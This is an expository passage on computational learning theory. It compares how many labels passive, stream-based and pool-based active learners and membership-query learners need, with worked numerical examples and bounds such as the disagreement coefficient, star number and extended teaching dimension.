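# Membership queries, random examples and streamed examples: when choosing the questions lowers the cost of learning

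## Three ways to obtain labels, and what is being counted

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how a program can recover an unknown rule from examples. The program, or learner, sees inputs such as prices, documents or strings of bits. Each input has a label, here always yes or no, determined by the unknown rule. The learner must produce a rule that predicts the labels of new inputs. Labeling inputs often takes much more work than collecting them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that labeling recorded speech phoneme by phoneme can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. Much of the theory therefore studies whether a learner can manage with fewer questions if it chooses them itself.

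In a simple example, a shop wants to predict whether a customer will accept future offers. Prices range from 0 to 1, and the customer accepts every price up to a private limit θ and refuses every price above it. The rule "accept up to θ" is a concept, and the set of all such rules, one for each possible θ, is the *concept class*. The learner assumes that the true rule belongs to this class. Offers arrive at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. This pattern is the *distribution*, and it determines how much a wrong guess matters. If the shop guesses a limit of 0.42 when the true limit is 0.45, it mispredicts the 3 percent of offers that fall between the two.

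*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines the usual standard of success, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner receives random labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of future inputs. It must do this whichever rule in the class is the true one and whatever distribution the inputs come from. The ε allows for inputs too rare to appear in a sample of sensible size, and the δ allows for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the shop chooses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, so that it accepts one wrong prediction in a thousand and a one-in-twenty chance of doing worse than that.

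All this assumes that some rule in the class fits every label, which is called the *realizable* case. A customer who refuses 0.3 on Monday and accepts 0.4 on Tuesday fits no threshold. In the *agnostic* case, the learner doesn't assume a perfect fit and aims for an error within ε of the best rule's. The difference matters more for learners that choose their questions, because they rely more on each answer. If the customer's limit is 0.3 but they wrongly accept 0.5 at the start of a binary search, every later question is above 0.5. The search then converges to 0.5, and the shop mispredicts a fifth of all offers.

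Classes also differ in how much they can express. The standard measure is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Price limits have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can accept or refuse any single price but can never refuse the lower of two prices and accept the higher. The PAC guarantee is possible only if the class has a finite VC dimension. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993) found in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* that the same condition holds even for a learner that can ask any yes-or-no question and knows the distribution. The choice of questions can still change how many the learner needs to ask.

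### Who picks the inputs

A passive learner controls nothing. Inputs come from the distribution with their labels attached, and the shop simply watches what the customer does.

In *stream-based active learning*, unlabelled inputs still come from the distribution one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request each one's label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a simple policy for deciding. The learner keeps track of the *version space*, the set of rules in the class that agree with every answer so far. If all of these rules give a new input the same label, the learner infers that label. Otherwise, it requests the label. In *pool-based active learning*, the learner has a fixed batch of unlabelled inputs from the distribution and can compare them all before choosing which to ask about. In both settings, the learner asks only about inputs drawn from the distribution.

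With a *membership query*, the learner may choose or construct any input and ask for its label, even if that input would never occur naturally. This suits problems where an experiment supplies the label. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast. Each input was a mutant strain together with a growth medium, and the label was whether the strain thrived. The materials cost a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost. In other fields, it is difficult to construct the input. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a program may identify which features to ask about but be unable to produce a convincing image that has them.

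Random examples and membership queries have been in the theory from the start. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) gave the learner two routines, one that returned random positive examples and one that said whether an input of the learner's choosing was an example. Valiant included the first because a rule might hold for only one input among exponentially many, and a learner with only the second routine would have to search for it one input at a time. Angluin then sorted the possible questions into six kinds, including the *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and is either told that it is right or given an input on which it is wrong. The stream and the pool became standard settings in the 1990s, according to Settles because people had difficulty labelling artificial inputs.

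### Two goals and four costs

Angluin's main goal was *exact identification*, in which the learner's single final guess must be the true rule. The PAC goal is small error under a distribution. The two goals can require very different numbers of labels, as Angluin's own example shows. The inputs are strings of n bits, and each rule in the class accepts exactly one string. If every answer is no, each question eliminates only one string, so exact identification by membership queries takes 2ⁿ − 1 questions in the worst case, or 1,048,575 for strings of 20 bits. For small error, Servedio sets out a general bound under which (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough for any class of N rules, which is about 17,000 here at the shop's settings. A PAC learner needs fewer labels because it may ignore a string that almost never turns up. Exact identification of the price limit is impossible, because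 an interval of possible limits remains after any finite number of yes-or-no answers.

Most papers report "cost" as the number of answers the learner receives. This number is called *label complexity* when the inputs come from a stream or pool, and *query complexity* when the learner makes up its own questions. Label complexity leaves out the unlabelled inputs that the learner looked at and passed over. That is harmless when inputs are free, as with web pages, but misleading when each one is a patient or a customer visit.

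Computing time is a separate matter. Servedio notes that, by the bound just given, polynomially many random examples contain enough information to learn any rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. Finding a rule that fits those examples may still be computationally infeasible. A learner can therefore need few labels and still be useless in practice, and well-chosen questions may reduce the computation even where the number of labels was not the obstacle.

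The theory most often leaves out the respondent's effort. Settles reviews measurements of people labelling four data sets and finds that labelling time can vary a good deal between items and between people. A selection method that ignored this variation sometimes did no better than random choice when judged by time instead of the number of labels. There is some reason to expect an efficient learner's questions to be hard to answer, because it asks where the answer is in doubt. The tenth question of a binary search for the customer's limit lies within 0.001 of that limit, and few customers know their limit that precisely.

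### The price limit in numbers

Take the passive shop first, and let it guess that the limit is the highest price it has seen the customer accept. The guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no offer has landed in the strip of width 0.001 just below θ. Each offer misses the strip with probability 0.999, so m offers all miss it with probability 0.999ᵐ, which falls to 0.05 at m = ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000. The shop needs 3,000 labels. (This calculation works for any distribution, if the strip is the one that holds a thousandth of the offers.)

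The shop could instead see the same 3,000 offers one at a time and request only the labels it cannot infer. If the customer has accepted 0.40 and refused 0.50, the shop already knows the answer for any price outside that gap. So the t-th offer needs a label only if it is closer to θ than every earlier offer on its own side. Among the first t offers, each is equally likely to be the nearest one below θ, so the chance that it is the t-th is at most 1/t. The same is true above θ. The chance that the t-th offer needs a label is therefore at most 2/t, and summing this over 3,000 offers gives roughly 2 ln 3,000, or 16 labels. (The sum is 17.2, but one side may have no offers early on, which lowers the expected number to 15.8 for a limit in the middle of the scale.) Most requests come early, with only about two in the last 2,000 offers. The shop ends with exactly the guess it would have made with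 all 3,000 labels, because the labels it requested imply the rest.

If the shop has all 3,000 offers as a pool, it can sort them and ask about the middle one, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. The limit could fall in any of 3,001 places among the sorted offers, and 12 answers are enough to find the right place.

A shop that can quote any price doesn't need the offers. It quotes 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. After 10 answers the interval is 1/1,024 wide, and any guess inside it is good enough.

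| Access | Offers drawn | Labels bought | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| Stream | 3,000 | about 16 on average | 5% |
| Pool | 3,000 | 12 | 5% |
| Membership queries, distribution known | none | 10 | none |

Nearly all of the saving comes from choosing each question based on earlier answers. The freedom to make up prices saves a further six labels against the stream and two against the pool, and it could hardly save more. Nowak, in *Generalized Binary Search*, points out that binary search in effect writes the threshold's location in binary, one digit per answer. Eight yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 256 different guesses, and since each guess is good enough for limits within 0.001 on either side, 256 of them cover only about half the scale, so every method needs at least nine answers. The pool comes close to this minimum because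 3,000 random prices almost always include one near the price that binary search would choose.

The passive figure is somewhat too high, which favours the active methods in the comparison. If the shop guesses the midpoint between the highest accepted and the lowest refused price, and offers are evenly spread, about 1,500 random examples are enough. *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg and Rivest, 1990) gives a lower bound of (1/2ε) ln(1/δ) for learners that only draw at random, which is also 1,500 here. Guessing the midpoint also reduces the stream to about 15 labels and binary search to 9, so the comparison hardly changes. The gap widens quickly as ε shrinks, because the number of labels grows like 1/ε for random examples and like log(1/ε) for the other two methods. Dasgupta notes that binary search takes about 20 labels where random labelling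 takes a million.

This may not carry over to other classes. With thresholds, there is a natural input close to every useful one, but with straight lines in the plane, a useful input can be far from any natural one. In that case, being able to invent inputs saves far more than two labels.

### Why invented questions still need the distribution

The last row of the table assumes the shop knew that offers were evenly spread. Without that knowledge, the shop can still narrow the limit to an interval about 0.001 wide with 10 questions, but if every offer the customer will receive falls inside that interval, it has learned nothing about any of them. Ten more questions would shrink the interval a thousandfold, and the offers could still all fall inside it. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) makes the general point that a learner with neither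 samples nor prior knowledge cannot learn anything useful about a distribution that puts all its weight where the learner has asked no questions. For this reason, the paper gives its query learner a supply of unlabelled inputs. Passive and pool-based learners don't have this problem, because their inputs already come from the distribution. Nor does a learner that wants exact identification, since its goal doesn't depend on a distribution.

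*On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning Using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992), a master's thesis that grew out of the work with Rivest, shows that for a family of classes that includes the price limit, a learner needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples, however many membership queries it adds. At the shop's settings this is just over 2,900. In the proof, an adversary picks a second limit θ′ so close to θ that the learner will almost certainly never look between the two. The adversary then chooses one price w in that gap and shifts a fraction ε of all offers onto it. Unless a random draw lands on w, the learner sees the same thing whether the limit is θ or θ′. The correct label for w differs between the two cases, so in one of them the learner is wrong on a fraction ε of offers. The chance that m draws all miss w is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and reducing it to about δ requires the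 stated number of draws.

Eisenberg and Rivest summarized the result by saying that membership queries cannot significantly reduce the number of random examples. This is consistent with the 16 labels above, because the bound applies to the number of draws inspected, not the number of labels requested. The argument depends only on whether a draw lands on w. Their model doesn't count draws and labels separately, since every random draw arrives with its label. The stream learner satisfies the bound by inspecting 3,000 examples, but it requests only 16 labels.

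Partial knowledge of the distribution can replace drawing examples from it. Eisenberg assumes only that the distribution is *smooth*, meaning that, for some known s, no interval of length a holds more than s·a of the probability. The learner then runs binary search until the interval is shorter than ε/s, which takes log₂(s/ε) questions and no draws. If offers are evenly spread, s is 1 and the learner again needs 10 questions. If offers might bunch up to fifty times more densely than that, it needs 16. The same knowledge barely helps a passive learner, which needs at least 1,500 examples even with it.

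## What random examples and a stream would cost

Few real customers decide by a single price limit. Suppose a customer weighs ten features of each offer, every feature scored relative to its average, and accepts when the weighted total is positive. This rule is a *halfspace*, which labels points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Here the boundary passes through the origin (the offer that is average in every respect), and the class of all such rules has VC dimension 10. The baseline for any freer way of asking is a shop that only watches. If the customer follows one of these rules exactly, that shop needs on the order of 1,000 labelled offers to bring its error down to 1 percent. If no rule in the class fits, it can need as many as 100,000.

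### The passive baseline

In the realizable case, a passive learner needs about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε labels for a class of VC dimension d, up to a constant factor. With ten features (d = 10), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 labels, 1,000 from the d term and 300 from the ln(1/δ) term.

The number of labels needed can't be much lower, as an example shows. Suppose the class can label ten inputs in every possible way. Nearly all draws are copies of the first input, and the other nine share 4 percent of draws equally, so each turns up about once in 225 draws. A learner with far fewer than 225 draws has seen few of the nine and can only guess at the rest. It gets about half of those wrong and errs on roughly 2 percent of draws. Most of its labels went to repeats of the first input, whereas a learner that could decline labels would need only ten, one for each input.

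The matching upper bound took much longer to find. According to *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026), a learner that outputs an arbitrary rule consistent with its data may need about log(1/ε) times as many examples, and for some classes every learner that outputs a rule from the class has this problem. Hanneke removed the extra factor in 2016 with a majority vote among rules fitted to different parts of the sample.

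In the agnostic case, the learner needs about d/ε² examples. The ε is squared because the learner has to compare two imperfect rules. If their error rates differ by ε, finding the better one is like telling a fair coin from one with a bias of about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

A customer who always gives the same answer to the same question can require as many examples as one who changes their mind. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study such consistent respondents when their rule lies outside the class. The number of examples needed then depends on the class's *diameter*, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules differ. It grows only like 1/ε when the diameter is finite, but still grows like 1/ε² when the diameter is infinite, as it is for price limits and halfspaces.

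Most real cases fall in between, and the best rule errs on a modest fraction ν of inputs. For these cases, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give the number of labels a passive learner needs as d(ν + ε)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best set of weights mispredicts the customer 5 percent of the time, the shop needs about 6,000 labels to come within 1 percentage point of that error rate.

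### Buying only the doubtful labels

The stream learner in the price example requested a label only when the rules in its version space disagreed, a method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. The method works for any class in the realizable case. Each label removes the rules that contradict it. Once the remaining rules disagree on less than a fraction ε of inputs, the learner stops and outputs any one of them.

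The true rule is always in the version space, so when the learner stops, any rule still there differs from it on less than ε of inputs. The learner can check the stopping condition with unlabelled inputs alone. For each new input, it looks for a rule that fits all the labels so far plus a "yes" for that input, and for one that fits them plus a "no". If it finds both, the label is in doubt. The learner can do this without listing every rule in the version space.

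The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs whose labels are still in doubt. The University of Washington's *Binary Classification* lecture notes illustrate it with lines in a plane. All the lines that still separate the known yes points from the known no points together cover a region between the two groups, and the learner can infer the label of any point outside that region.

On any given set of draws, the rule requests a subset of the labels that a passive learner would have requested, so it never uses more. How many it saves depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks. This region can shrink more slowly than the error, because candidate rules that are each wrong on very few inputs may be wrong on different ones, which leaves almost every input in the region.

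The *disagreement coefficient* measures this effect. For each r, the rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of inputs have a disagreement region, the set of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's probability to r, over all r down to ε. Its standard symbol is θ, which from here on means the coefficient, not the price limit. In the price example, the rules within r of the true one are the limits at most r above or below the true limit. Together they disagree on a strip of width 2r, so θ = 2.

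The label count comes from dividing the stream into rounds, each of which halves the error. If all surviving rules have error at most r, the learner must inspect about d/r new inputs to halve that bound, as a passive learner would. But the disagreement region has probability at most θr, so only about θr · d/r = θd of those inputs need a label. Going from an error near 1 down to ε takes log₂(1/ε) rounds, which gives about θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, again ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The number of inputs inspected doubles each round and adds up to about 2d/ε, so the stream learner needs fewer labels than a passive learner but inspects as many inputs. For the price limit with ε = 0.001, the formula gives 2 ln 1,000, or about 14 labels, close to the 16 counted directly.

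For the ten-feature customer, assume that offers point in all directions equally often. Two halfspaces whose boundaries are tilted by an angle φ disagree on a fraction φ/π of offers, so the rules that disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction r of offers are tilted from it by at most πr. These rules can differ from the true rule only on offers in a thin band around its boundary. In ten dimensions this band holds about 7.3r of the offers, so θ is about 7.3. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives roughly 340 labels, compared with 1,000 for the passive learner. At ε = 0.0001, it gives roughly 670, compared with 100,000. θ grows roughly as 2.5 times the square root of the number of features, because in high dimensions more of the offers lie close to any given boundary.

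A proof that active learning helps for a new class or distribution often consists mostly of bounding θ. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, gives a bound of order log(1/ε) for halfspaces through the origin when the data are log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound for decision trees. In the worst case θ is 1/ε, and the guarantee for active learning is no better than the passive one.

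### Being choosier, and what it costs to decide at once

The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method requests a label even if only one surviving rule in a million disagrees with the rest, and the answer to such a question is nearly always the expected one. *Query by committee* avoids many of these questions. The learner draws two rules at random from the version space and requests the label only if they disagree, so it usually skips inputs on which nearly all the surviving rules agree. Zhang and Zhou list Freund and colleagues (1997) among the first to prove exponential savings for linear separators. The 1997 analysis covers halfspaces through the origin with inputs spread uniformly over directions. It assumes that the true rule is drawn at random from a known prior, and it gives a label count of order d·log(1/ε), without the factor θ. The method depends on each answer removing a fair share of the version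 space on average, which happens in this setting.

The price limit example shows how much being selective helps. Suppose that offers are evenly spread, that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the shop stops once the gap between the highest accepted and lowest refused price is below 0.001. If two limits are drawn at random from the gap, an offer near the middle is the most likely to be accepted under one and refused under the other, so the shop could go further and buy only offers in the middle third. The averages are as follows.

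| Rule for buying a label | Offers inspected | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer in the gap | 2,000 | 15 |
| Two random survivors disagree | 5,100 | 13 |
| Offer in the middle third of the gap | 4,400 | 11 |
| Binary search with invented prices | none | 10 |

A pool learner that holds 2,000 offers can sort them and use 11 labels to find the same gap as the first rule. The stream learner needs four more labels because it has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. It can save those four labels by waiting for better offers, as the third row shows, but then it inspects more than twice as many offers. A pool learner never needs more labels than a stream learner on the same inputs, since it can go through its pool in order as if it were a stream. It can also do things that no stream learner can, such as comparing whole sets of questions. The method in *Improved Algorithms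 for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* searches the disagreement region for the best subset to label.

A difference of four labels is small, but it can be much larger in other classes. Sharma considers halfspaces through the origin in three or more dimensions, with data whose tails are heavy enough that θ can reach the order of 1/ε. A learner with a fixed number of unlabelled inputs may then need about 1/ε labels. A learner that keeps every input it has drawn, and can keep drawing until it finds suitable ones, still needs only logarithmically many labels. Whether this is useful depends on how easy unlabelled inputs are to obtain, and no bound on the number of unlabelled inputs needed holds for all such distributions.

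### Classes for which selection cannot help

The savings described so far depend on the input distribution. A designer who knows little about future inputs would want to know which classes need only a logarithmic number of labels under every distribution. For pool-based learning without noise, Hanneke and Yang identified these classes in 2015 using the *star number*.

A set of inputs forms a star around a rule in the class if, for each input, the class also contains a rule that labels that input differently and all the others the same. The star number s is the size of the largest star. Price limits have star number 2. A small shift of the limit can change the label of just the nearest price below it or just the nearest price above it, but a shift large enough to change the label of a price farther away also changes the label of one of these two. *Decision stumps* are rules that apply a threshold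 to one of d features, and their star number is 2d according to *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025).

A large star is bad for any learner that must pick from given inputs. As long as the answers match the central rule, each one rules out only that input as the exception, and any unasked input could still be it. As Wang and Dughmi restate the theorem, an infinite class with a finite star number needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels from a pool, whatever the distribution. If the star number is infinite, some distribution requires on the order of 1/ε labels. No class has a worst case in between, such as 1/√ε.

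Intervals on a line are the standard bad case. Suppose a customer can take deliveries only during one interval of the day, and the shop offers n evenly spaced times, all equally often. The interval may be so short that it contains just one of them. As with Angluin's one-string rules, each "no" then eliminates only one of the n possibilities, and the learner may need n − 1 labels. With 1,000 times and an error target just below 0.001, it needs up to 999. A passive learner has a 95 percent chance of seeing the one acceptable time within 3,000 draws, so choosing the questions saves about a factor of three. Wang and Dughmi point out that inventing times doesn't rescue the learner here, because a time outside the interval gives no hint of where the interval is. (The same example, bent onto a curve, makes trouble for halfspaces with an offset, and there invented inputs do help.)

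A stream learner does as well as a pool learner if we only distinguish label counts that grow as log(1/ε) from those that grow as 1/ε. Zhang and Zhou show that a disagreement-based learner needs at most about s·d·log(1/ε) labels for every distribution, and when s is infinite, the pool learner can't guarantee logarithmic growth either.

The worst case can overstate how many labels the learner needs, though. If the delivery interval covers a fifth of the day, five random questions are enough on average to hit it. The learner can then find each end by binary search, and fewer than 30 labels bring the error below 0.001. High label counts come almost entirely from very short intervals. For those, guessing that the customer refuses everything would have been nearly right from the start, and the learner uses about 1/ε labels to make sure of that.

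This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proved that, without noise, any passive learner for a class of finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that needs asymptotically fewer labels for all nontrivial targets and distributions. The theorem covers intervals too, because it fixes the interval first and then lets ε shrink. How small ε must be before the savings begin depends on the interval, which the learner doesn't know. In *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues study learning curves and note that most earlier work sought uniform guarantees instead. Someone who must set the number of questions in advance needs a uniform guarantee.

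### When the answers are noisy

A single wrong label can make the Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method permanently delete the best rule. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni extended the method to the agnostic case by making deletion more cautious. For each new input, their learner finds the best-fitting rule that labels it "yes" and the best-fitting one that labels it "no". If one rule makes clearly fewer mistakes on the data so far, the learner infers that rule's label. If the two are close, it requests the label. The comparison uses all the inputs seen, including those with inferred labels, because the inputs with requested labels cluster in the doubtful region and would misrepresent the rest.

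Such methods need about θ·d·(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) labels, according to Zhang and Zhou's summary, where ν is again the error of the best rule. For the ten-feature customer at ε = 0.01, the numbers of labels needed by these methods and by passive learning compare as follows, with constants and smaller logarithms left out.

| Error of the best rule (ν) | Passive labels | Disagreement-based labels |
|---|---|---|
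| 0 | 1,000 | 340 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 410 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 30,000 |

In the last row, the guarantee for active learning is worse than the passive one because of the factor θ, but the term ν²/ε² is unavoidable. Suppose two rules differ only on a fraction 2ν of inputs, where the customer's answers are almost random. If one rule is better than the other by ε, the customer agrees with it on these inputs only about ε/(4ν) more often than half the time, and detecting this takes on the order of ν²/ε² answers. A learner that chooses its questions can ask all of them about these inputs, while a passive learner gets only a fraction 2ν of its labels there and so needs about ν/ε² in total. Choosing therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν, but for a fixed ν both numbers grow like 1/ε², so the exponential saving is lost.

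For two decades it was unclear whether even this smaller saving was possible for every class, because the leading term of every general upper bound included θ or a similar factor. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, settled the question with an algorithm whose label bound has no such factor in its leading term. For every concept class, that term is smaller than the number of labels passive learning needs by a factor proportional to ν. This would reduce the 30,000 in the last row of the table to roughly 4,000. The result concerns only the leading term, and the other terms matter more when ν is tiny. Those terms can't vanish for every class, because intervals still need 1/ε labels when ν = 0.

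Another way to avoid θ is to compare an algorithm with the best possible one for the same problem. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) note that disagreement-based methods are inefficient on some inputs. Their algorithm stays within a factor of about log N of the optimum for a class of N rules.

These agnostic bounds hold under any kind of noise, but real respondents tend to be unsure mostly near the boundary of what they would accept. *Tsybakov noise* models this by assuming that the best possible rule is in the class and that answers can come arbitrarily close to a coin toss, but only on a small share of inputs. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how small that share is, with larger values meaning less noise. Hanneke and colleagues established in 2026 that the optimal number of labels for a passive learner is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α).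 The dependence on ε runs from the agnostic 1/ε² as α approaches 0 to the realizable 1/ε as α approaches 1. At α = 1/2, the ten-feature shop would need about 10,000 labels for the class term, compared with 1,000 in the realizable case and 100,000 in the agnostic case.

If the uncertain region is narrow and the learner may repeat a question, the exponential saving can return. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example with N equally common inputs in a row, where the chance of a "yes" rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few steps of an unknown point. A learner can find the point with about log N · log log N labels by running a binary search, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. A passive learner needs on the order of N labels, because only those near the point are informative and random inputs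 seldom fall there. Repeating a question helps only if each answer is fresh, so the learner gains nothing from a customer who remembers the first reply and repeats it.

The learner can also decline to predict on doubtful inputs. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, allows this for a controlled penalty and obtains a computationally efficient algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels, without assuming low noise. In the two-rule example above, the learner used (ν/ε)² questions on inputs where the customer has almost no preference. With abstention, it can leave those inputs undecided. This suits a shop that can pass such offers to a salesperson, but not one that has to decide every case itself.

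## How many questions a learner needs when it may ask about any input

Stream and pool learners sometimes need many labels because none of the inputs they have is a good question. A learner with membership queries can make up any input, so the number of labels it needs depends on whether a good question exists at all. For a class with finitely many rules, counting the possible answers gives a first limit on the number of questions.

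### The log₂ N minimum

Suppose the class has N rules and the learner must identify the right one exactly. After q yes-or-no questions, the learner has seen one of at most 2^q sequences of answers, and it names one rule for each sequence. It therefore needs 2^q ≥ N, or at least log₂ N questions. If all N rules are equally likely, the average number of questions is also at least log₂ N, even if the learner chooses its questions at random.

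The learner reaches this minimum when every question splits the remaining rules in half. Binary search does this for 1,024 possible price limits and takes 10 questions. A shop learning which of ten products a customer likes also needs 10 questions if any combination is possible, because there are 1,024 combinations and each answer rules out half of those that remain.

A learner never needs more than N − 1 questions to identify one of N rules, because any two remaining rules disagree on some input, and asking about that input eliminates at least one of them. The number of questions needed in the worst case is therefore between log₂ N and N − 1 for every finite class, as Bshouty and Makhoul (2018) note in *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*. For 1,024 rules, the range is 10 to 1,023 questions.

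### Single-point rules and the choice of goal

The single-point rules from Angluin's example, each of which accepts exactly one string of n bits, are among those that take the most questions to learn, with 2ⁿ − 1 in the worst case. Asking about the strings in random order only halves that number on average, to about half a million questions for 20-bit strings.

Equivalence queries don't reduce the number of questions if the learner may propose only rules from the class, because the teacher can reject each proposed rule by returning the one string that rule accepts. If the learner may propose any rule, one query is enough. The learner proposes the rule that accepts no strings, and the teacher must return the only counterexample, which is the string the correct rule accepts.

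If the goal is small error, the class is easy. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule in it accepts two strings. As with the delivery times, 3,000 random labels are enough, and if none is a "yes", the learner can predict "no" for everything. The length of the strings makes no difference. (Angluin's own version of this learner has to name a string, and the bound for it grows in proportion to n.)

For 20-bit strings, relaxing the goal therefore reduces the labels needed from about a million to 3,000. Knowing the distribution and choosing the questions reduces them only by about another factor of three, as it did for the delivery times, so the goal matters at least as much as the kind of access the learner has. For example, predicting which random combinations will fail to open a lock takes hardly any labels, although opening it requires the exact combination.

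### The extended teaching dimension

A class of price limits and a class of single-point rules can have the same number of rules, so log₂ N can be the same for both. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) introduced a measure that can distinguish them, the *extended teaching dimension* (ETD). For each labelling of all the inputs, including labellings that no rule in the class produces, consider the smallest set of inputs such that at most one rule in the class agrees with the labelling on every input in the set. The ETD is the size of the largest of these sets.

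Goldman and Kearns's earlier *teaching dimension* is the number of labels that a teacher who knows the rule would have to show. It covers only labellings that some rule in the class produces. For single-point rules it is 1, because the teacher can show the accepted string, but this is far too low for a learner that has to find that string. The ETD also covers the labelling that rejects every string, which needs 2ⁿ − 1 labels before only one rule is left.

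No learner can be sure of finding the right rule with fewer questions than the ETD. If every answer follows the labelling that needs the most inputs, at least two rules still fit after fewer answers than the ETD, and the learner can't know which is right.

The upper bound comes from a majority vote. For every input, the learner finds the label that most of the remaining rules give. By the definition of ETD, there is a set of at most ETD inputs on which no more than one rule matches all the majority labels, and the learner asks about those inputs. If every answer agrees with the majority, at most one rule is left. If an answer disagrees, it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, and the learner starts again with the rest. This can happen at most log₂ N times, so the total is about ETD · log₂ N questions.

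The learner can improve on this by first asking the questions on which the most rules go against the majority. If the first surprising answer then comes at the i-th question, at most a fraction 1/i of the rules survive it, so a surprise that takes longer to arrive also eliminates more. Bshouty and Makhoul give the resulting bounds, which go back to Moshkov and Hegedüs. If q is the number of questions that the best learner needs in the worst case, then for any class of at least three rules

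max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ q ≤ ETD + (ETD / log₂ ETD) · log₂ N.

Moshkov also constructed classes that need at least a constant fraction of the questions the upper bound allows, so improving the bound by more than a constant factor requires further assumptions.

These quantities are easy to work out by hand for a small class. Suppose a customer can take deliveries at only one of four times. The shop can offer each time separately. It can also offer a choice of any time after noon, which it wouldn't normally do.

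| Customer's only time | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 | 16:00 | Any time after noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 11:00 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 14:00 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 16:00 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

With only the four ordinary offers, any labelling that contains a "yes" is easy, because that one label leaves at most one rule. The labelling with four "no"s is harder, because two of its labels leave two rules and it takes a third to leave one. The ETD is therefore 3. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the bounds put q between 3 and 6.8, and its true value is 3.

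With the made-up offer included, the ETD falls to 2. If a labelling has "no" for all four times, the label in the last column leaves two rules, and one more label leaves a single rule. The bounds are now 2 and 6, and the shop needs 2 questions. It asks whether the customer could take a delivery after noon, then asks about one of the two remaining times.

The differences are larger with 1,024 rules. In the last row of the next table, the shop can also make ten broad offers. Each offer covers a different half of the times, and the ten answers together identify the right time.

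| Class of 1,024 rules | ETD | Lower bound | Upper bound | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | 2 | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| One acceptable time | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 1,023 |
| One acceptable time, with ten broad offers | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

When the ETD is small, a simpler upper bound of ETD · ⌈ln N⌉ is tighter, and it gives 14 for the price limits instead of 22. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, by Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, proves a bound of this form for all the usual kinds of question, including equivalence queries, each with its own version of the dimension. Angluin's survey *Queries Revisited* (2001) covers eight such measures.

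### When greedy halving is enough

The majority-vote method is hard to use in practice, because finding the smallest set of inputs to ask about is NP-hard. So is finding the best overall sequence of questions. The usual substitute is *generalized binary search*, which always asks the question that splits the remaining rules most evenly. Bshouty and Makhoul show that it never needs more than ln N times the optimal number of questions, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. For 1,024 rules, this guarantee still allows seven times the optimum. ("Polynomial" here refers to the number of rules and inputs, which may itself be enormous.)

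*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives a two-part condition under which the greedy method needs only a constant times log N questions. The first part uses each rule's average label, where "yes" counts as +1, "no" counts as −1, and each input is weighted by a chosen probability. The *coherence parameter* c\* is the smallest number for which some choice of probabilities keeps every rule's average between −c\* and c\*. If all the price limits lie strictly between 0 and 1, every rule accepts price 0 and refuses price 1. Giving each of these two prices probability ½ makes every average zero, so c\* = 0.

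The second part concerns how abruptly labels change from one input to the next. Two inputs are *k-neighbors* if at most k rules label them differently, where a rule and its exact opposite count as one. The class is *k-neighborly* if a chain of k-neighbors connects every pair of inputs. The class of price limits is 1-neighborly because raising the price past one limit changes the label under only one rule.

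Nowak proves that generalized binary search then finishes within

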